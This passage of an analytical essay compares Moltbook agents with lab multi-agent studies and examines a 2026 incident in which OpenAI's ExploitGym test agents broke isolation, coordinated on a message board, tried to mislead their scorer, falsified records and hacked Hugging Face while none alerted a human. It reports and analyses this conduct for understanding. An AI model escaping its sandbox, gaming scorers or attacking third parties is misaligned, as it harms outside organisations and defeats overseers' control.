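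The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the Twitter figure describes who follows whom, and a follow takes one click and lasts until someone undoes it. Di Ciocco and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using comments on Moltbook and Reddit over periods of about six months. Among groups of three users, one-way, broadcast-like exchanges dominated Moltbook, while Reddit had more mutual exchanges and more chains of replies.

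Part of that difference arises because a smaller share of accounts commented on Moltbook, and two accounts can't answer each other's comments unless both write some. About 25% of Moltbook's active accounts ever wrote a comment, compared with 41% on early Reddit. Even allowing for this, agents on Moltbook seem to have returned contact much less often than people do.

### Agents with memory, goals or a shared task

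Other experiments gave agents memory and planning features that most Moltbook agents lacked. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) put 25 agents in a simulated town. The scaffold stored each agent's experiences as text and retrieved relevant ones before the agent acted. It also had the model draw general conclusions from those experiences and plan the agent's day.

The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the number of agents who knew about it rose from one to 13, and five of the 12 invited agents turned up. When an agent turns up because of an earlier conversation, another agent's words have affected its later behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for this effect on Moltbook and did not find it.

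The town experiment shows that one conversation can influence how the same general kind of model behaves later, when its scaffold stores and retrieves the right text. It doesn't show that agents will form a society if left alone, because the researchers supplied the idea for the party and designed the experiment to encourage social life. A defender of the autocomplete view could add that invited guests usually turn up in stories too, so the model may have been reproducing a familiar pattern.

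In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each pick a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees only its own recent rounds, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

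With ten names, two agents that choose at random agree one time in ten. With all four models tested, whole populations settled on a single name after repeated rounds with changing partners. Groups also tended to favour certain names even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A small group that always chose a different name could overturn the convention if it reached a certain size.

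This is a real convention, because any name would have worked and no one chose it for the group. But it is little evidence of understanding. Mathematicians have shown that imaginary agents in naming games also reach agreement, even though they only store words and, after a successful round, discard all but the one that matched. The experiment is more useful for interpreting Moltbook, since it shows that language models adjust to each other when they have a record of past rounds and a reason to agree.

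*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) suggests that in some settings language-model agents adjust to each other too much. It compares people, language-model agents and simpler statistical programs on a task in which groups search for a high-scoring location over several rounds. The language-model agents copied each other more than the people or any of the programs did. For two of the programs, copying correlated strongly with higher scores (0.87 to 0.90). For language-model agents in the default setup, the correlation was only 0.25.

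The language-model agents seem to have copied locations largely regardless of how well those locations had scored. This supports the autocomplete view, which predicts that agents will copy what is in their context, whereas a capable searcher would copy successes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia cite other controlled studies that also found that agents conform to others and follow majorities, which allowed them to coordinate in larger groups than people typically can.

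Taken with the Moltbook results, these experiments suggest that the agents' failure to influence each other on Moltbook came from the scaffold and the site rather than from a lack of capacity in the models. In the laboratory, models readily copied other agents' choices when they could see them and the choices mattered to the task. On Moltbook, an agent's next post might come days later, in a context that included nothing from the earlier exchange.

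### How the predictions did

As expected, the topics of posts fit every view, because they include themes from human forums and fiction, problems from the agents' own work, and subjects that suit an AI talking to other AIs. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified about 2.5 million posts and comments. The largest group, at 22.5%, concerned identity, memory, consciousness or existence, followed by abstract opinions and technical subjects at about 21% each.

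The evidence on mutual influence fit the autocomplete and role-play views better than the AGI view. Hostility spread within threads, as one would expect if agents echo the text in front of them or adopt a tone that suits the thread. Li and colleagues found no lasting effect on later posts. But the AGI view's prediction that agents would change how they do later tasks remains untested, because none of these studies observed the work that agents did for their owners.

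The lack of lasting relationships also matches the autocomplete view's prediction, but the AGI view predicts such ties only among agents with memory. The agents in Generative Agents had memory, but only in a small town that researchers had built for the purpose.

The best-documented new convention on Moltbook, mbc-20, imitated a human one, as the autocomplete view predicted. Its name and format come from BRC-20, a way of creating tokens on Bitcoin. But people probably started mbc-20 to make money, so it isn't clear that agents copied anything on their own initiative. In the naming game, agents produced new conventions that solved a problem, as the AGI view predicted, but the researchers had set the problem and supplied the names.

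Moltbook offered little chance to test division of labour, because its agents had no common project. It also doesn't show what agents do after humans stop prompting them. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting at least two days before the end of Zerhoudi's 40-day study. By October, the number of agents active each week had fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000. None of the views predicted that the agents would stop, and they most likely did so because their owners lost interest and switched them off.

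The role-play view implied that agents would act out the descriptions they received. Feng and colleagues compared what agents wrote with their public descriptions, using a threshold that 5% of random pairings would pass. Only 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments passed, so the descriptions had almost no connection with the posts. This would be a serious problem for the role-play view if the public description shaped the agent's character. But in OpenClaw, the private SOUL.md file mainly does that, and it may be quite different from the line or two on the agent's profile.

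## The message board of OpenAI's test agents and the quarrel over how to describe it

Moltbook's agents had no common project, so the site could hardly show whether agents can work together. A better test came by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking ability. Each agent got a program with a specified flaw and had to use it to retrieve a piece of hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many got around their isolation, set up a message board, tried to mislead the program that would score them, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

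*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents wrote and did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A network with a shared problem

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve with the specified flaw, and the instructions ruled out any other method. On 8 July an agent called PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

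Excluding files, 53% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could categorise shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, 10% reported results, 5% coordinated work and 4% were automatic logs. About 25,000 messages named a particular recipient. Agents often had long exchanges, whereas most threads on Moltbook contained no replies to comments.

Within hours the agents had a general way to produce correct answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, many of them spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

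PHASEONE10841 was running out of budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. The old agent passed on its notes, and the new one, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), began to assign work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often handed parts to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

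The agents claimed ownership of jobs, wrote HOLD to stop others from interfering, and wrote VETO to object. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, waited for a veto and replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. The system also sometimes failed, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody did.

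Personal mailboxes are the clearest example of a convention spreading among the agents. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but it went unused. About five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, made its own because the main list had grown too long. Other agents took up the idea, and at least one wrote that it was copying a new convention. The agents adopted mailboxes to solve a real problem, though a defender of the autocomplete view would point out that mailboxes are an old human invention.

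### Agents that ended their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could disable the agent running them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while supplying information to the rest. When one volunteer failed to report back, others warned everybody not to repeat its test, and the agents became more careful. Li, Li and Zhou had looked for lasting influence of this kind on Moltbook and found none.

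In the best-documented cases, the volunteer thought it had little to lose. Agents called a run "poisoned" once its record showed an answer obtained in a forbidden way, because they expected the scorer to reject whatever that run submitted later. Suppose a test will ruin the volunteer's own run but raise the chance of success of $N$ other agents by $d$ each. If the volunteer's own chance of passing is $p$, and it gives another agent's success a weight $w$ compared with its own, it should agree when

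$$wNd > p$$

With 300 other agents and an increase of 0.01 for each (both numbers are invented), $Nd$ is 3. An agent with an even chance of passing should then agree only if $w$ is above about 0.17. A poisoned agent with a 1% chance should agree if $w$ is above 0.003, so we can learn very little from its sacrifice about how much weight it gave to the others.

By contrast, one agent that still had something to lose dropped a risky test because it judged the danger to its score too great, even though it had proposed that kind of test and several others had then tried it. Some agents, however, arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. This put their scores at some risk and couldn't benefit them, because their runs would be over.

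Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part in the attack, after concluding that it was malicious. Another agent kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, yet of the 533 active on the board as it grew, over 90% joined. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to. Roberts, in *Why AI Isn’t Conscious*, reports that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose called some of the agents "conscientious objectors", which seems too favorable a description.

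### What the investigators could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they believe these cover most of what happened on the board. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine. Those dates excluded the agents' use of message boards during training, which began in May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could also remove anything that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that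 they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

The newsletter Notes from the Circus concludes that OpenAI chose the evidence and made the investigators less critical. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, although OpenAI twice invited the three investigators back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

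A more serious problem is that people couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Something like the ELIZA effect may therefore have biased the evidence before any person saw it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small and obvious tests.

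### Patel's essay and the objections

In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) retells the story for a general audience. He describes three "civilizations" of agents that rose and fell at OpenAI between May and July, the second of which attacked Hugging Face. He calls the affair a conspiracy and compares PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big] to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He writes that agents that found the board became "giddy with excitement".

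Some of Patel's evidence for the agents' emotions is weaker than it looks. He says that PHASEONE10841 was delighted, and quotes a line that starts with "Excitement" in brackets. That line is the investigators' paraphrase, and the bracketed word is a label for text that readers can't see. Another agent's "OH MY GOD!" is verbatim, but a model trained on human writing would probably write that in the same situation whether or not it felt anything.

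The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprinted and endorsed the core of Seth's argument in a post of 31 August, *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. According to Seth, agents experience nothing, so they can't get frustrated, die or sacrifice themselves. He also denies that they think, want or figure things out, and compares them to water running down a slope. He fears that Patel's language will draw attention away from OpenAI's poor safeguards, mislead people about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

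Olson similarly argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that a scientist could describe a virus in the same dramatic terms, since infections also involve complex interactions and coordination. She thinks the word "civilization" encourages readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has shown that they exist.

The critics are right about the safeguards. Olson writes that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) relays an estimate that monitors reading the agents' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but those monitors weren't running. It is less clear that Patel's language hides these failures, since his essay also describes how OpenAI noticed a crash in early July, fixed the immediate fault and missed the agents' messages.

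OpenAI's own explanation is less dramatic. Olson summarises it as reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorised communication. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests edits the tests instead. But OpenAI also used the language of goals. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* quotes its first statement, which called the models "hyper-focused" on finding a solution. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun suggests that such statements are mainly publicity, because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. That is a good reason to distrust the company's choice of words, but the investigators checked the agents' activity themselves.

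Patel defended his language in an addendum, writing that if he had met an alien species that behaved like this, he would have called it a civilization without hesitation. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes him as saying that the behaviour is "impossible" to make sense of without concepts such as intention, whereas Olson quotes him as saying "difficult". If he wrote "difficult", he was claiming only that the concepts are useful.

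Shortly after the report appeared, Cotra said she had expected to find that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and was surprised that most wanted information about the scorer. She was also struck by how readily they helped each other and how human the pressure on volunteers seemed. She felt that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is a personal judgment, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover. Her judgment depends on agents being able to coordinate and pursue goals, and the incident would be just as alarming if they felt nothing.

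### One episode in two vocabularies

An agent called KAM1196A agreed to run a test that would almost certainly ruin its own task. Someone using Patel's kind of language might say that KAM1196A promised to lay down its life for its comrades, then lost its nerve and begged for two more hours. In this telling, another agent reminded it that it was doomed anyway and that its death would save hundreds, and after a struggle with its conscience, KAM1196A kept its word.

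In mechanical terms, a model generated a message agreeing to a test and later one proposing a two-hour delay. The scaffold added a message from another run to the model's context. That message repeated the agreement, described the run as disqualified and said the result would help hundreds of other runs. The model then generated text that compared the options and ended with a decision to go ahead.

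Olson quotes Patel's version of this agent's reasoning, "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", which makes the decision look like an impulse. In the fuller excerpt in the investigators' report, the agent's "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, and the agent decided on the sacrifice after weighing fairness and the value of the result to others.

Both accounts fit what happened, but the mechanical account would have fitted a refusal equally well, because it only describes which text followed which. Predicting the agent's decision would require specifying which features of the message mattered. For example, the message could have said that another agent had already completed the test. We would then expect KAM1196A to cancel if it wanted to help the group, since its sacrifice would gain nothing, but to go ahead if it was responding to the urgent tone and the reminder of its promise.

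Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, describe agents as stories that act themselves out. They cite an agent that had apparently paused during the attack and rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In their view, the message moved it onto a different narrative track. A worker waiting for permission would also start at "GO", so the episode doesn't favour their reading over a plainer one. A neutral message with the same content would be a better test, because the role-play view predicts that the agent needs drama to restart, while such a worker would start without it.

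Researchers could run both tests by restarting the model from the same point with different messages. The investigators had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either.

### When "wants" is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether such words are justified. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The stance is justified only if it helps to predict what a system does. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because the law of gravity already predicts its fall.

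Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as stochastic parrots. Notes from the Circus takes the opposite view. It retells the incident as the work of systems "built to climb toward scores", without attributing any wishes to the agents, and claims that nothing else in the story has to change.

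The scorer had no check on the agents' methods, which counts against that claim. Agents that took whatever route led to a high score would have submitted their answers on the first day. Their actions make sense only on the false assumption that the scorer would examine their methods. If they wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would check, we would expect them to spend days working on the imaginary check, and to stop if they learned the truth. The retelling could include an internal state that represents the scorer, guides the agents' actions and can be wrong, but that is more or less what Dennett meant by a belief.

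PHASEONE[big]'s behaviour fits as well. It helped with the attack in the hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection. Seth's comparison with water doesn't fit this, because water keeps flowing along an open route whether or not it leads to the sea.

Much of the evidence for these beliefs comes from chains of thought, which can misstate the causes of a model's behaviour. But the agents' choice of projects is also evidence for them, and Dennett's test depends on what the agents did.

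Patel's more colourful words do poorly on the same test. "Death" suggests that agents would resist the end of a run, but their reasoning mostly weighed the remaining budget against the chance of passing. "Giddy" predicts nothing more than a plain statement about finding a useful tool would. "Civilization" may even mislead, since it suggests institutions that outlast their members, and most of the activity stopped when a large share of the runs ended at once on 12 July.

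### Whose goals they were

Someone could accept all this and still argue that an agent's goals are always its makers'. On this view, the agents had no goals of their own, because OpenAI trained the models, wrote the instructions and started the runs. This is right about where the goals came from, since any wish an agent had to pass ExploitGym surely came from its training and instructions.

The argument fails to predict the agents' behaviour in this case. OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could use particular flaws, and wanted them to work in isolation. Anyone predicting from those aims would have expected the agents to try the specified flaw and report failure when it didn't work. A defender can reply that the real goal was whatever the training had rewarded. But then "the makers' goal" means only a goal that the makers caused, and they may not share it. Similarly, parents who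 reward only good marks may end up with a child who cheats, even though they never wanted that.

People probably find the argument attractive because they want to hold companies responsible, but companies can be responsible without it. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog, not the owner, wanted to bite.

### Coordination, goals and feelings

Seth and Patel each combine claims that need different evidence. The claim that the agents coordinated is the best supported. It rests on who sent what to whom and what other agents then did, and ants in a colony also coordinate in this sense. The investigators also think the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability would have, but they had no group of isolated agents to compare it with.

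There is good evidence that the agents pursued goals in Dennett's sense, but it is less certain what those goals were. GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, altruism was a common theme on the board but a minor reason for joining the attack.

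Nothing in the incident supports the claim that the agents felt something, because their exclamations and talk of sacrifice are about equally likely whether or not they did. The incident doesn't justify Seth's certainty that they felt nothing either, which has to come from a theory of consciousness. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that agents can't want things or figure them out in the sense that matters for prediction. He needs a separate argument for that. It isn't enough to say that agents do what their code tells them, because although the scaffold is ordinary code, nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line.

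### Why coordination appeared here and not on Moltbook

The two networks differed in almost every way that could matter:

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's test | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whichever one each owner chose | About 95% a very persistent research model, the rest GPT-5.6 Sol | Copies of one model may understand each other's notes easily |
| Training | Varied | Included collaboration with other agents in some cases | The agents may have practised this kind of work |
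| Memory | Short visits and saved notes | Runs that could last for days, and shared files | Agents could return to a conversation |
| Task | None in common | Similar tasks with the same scorer | One agent's discovery could help all the others |
| Members | Agents whose owners signed them up | Mostly agents that were looking for a way round an impossible task | The most persistent agents selected themselves |

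The shared task seems the most likely explanation, since agents in the naming game also coordinated when they had a reason to. Training may matter just as much. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training could explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers, but the question was outside their scope. If so, OpenAI had partly taught the agents to help one another so readily.

The two cases differ in five ways, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered. OpenAI's test can't isolate the effect of the model either. About 95% of the attackers came from the persistent model, but without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started, we can't tell which kind was more likely to join.

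The kind of evidence also differs. On Moltbook, researchers measured the average content of public posts, while the investigators at OpenAI could trace one agent's discovery into another agent's reasoning. They were investigating because an attack had occurred. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board, and if agents in other tests found each other and did nothing remarkable, nobody would have written a report about it.

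A proper experiment would put copies of one model on a harmless message board and vary one thing at a time, such as giving some groups a shared problem and others unrelated problems, or removing the memory from half of them. It would need many groups in each condition because chance may play a large part. About five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its request, other agents in the same test set up a different board. They had the same kinds of model and task, but their board attracted far fewer agents.
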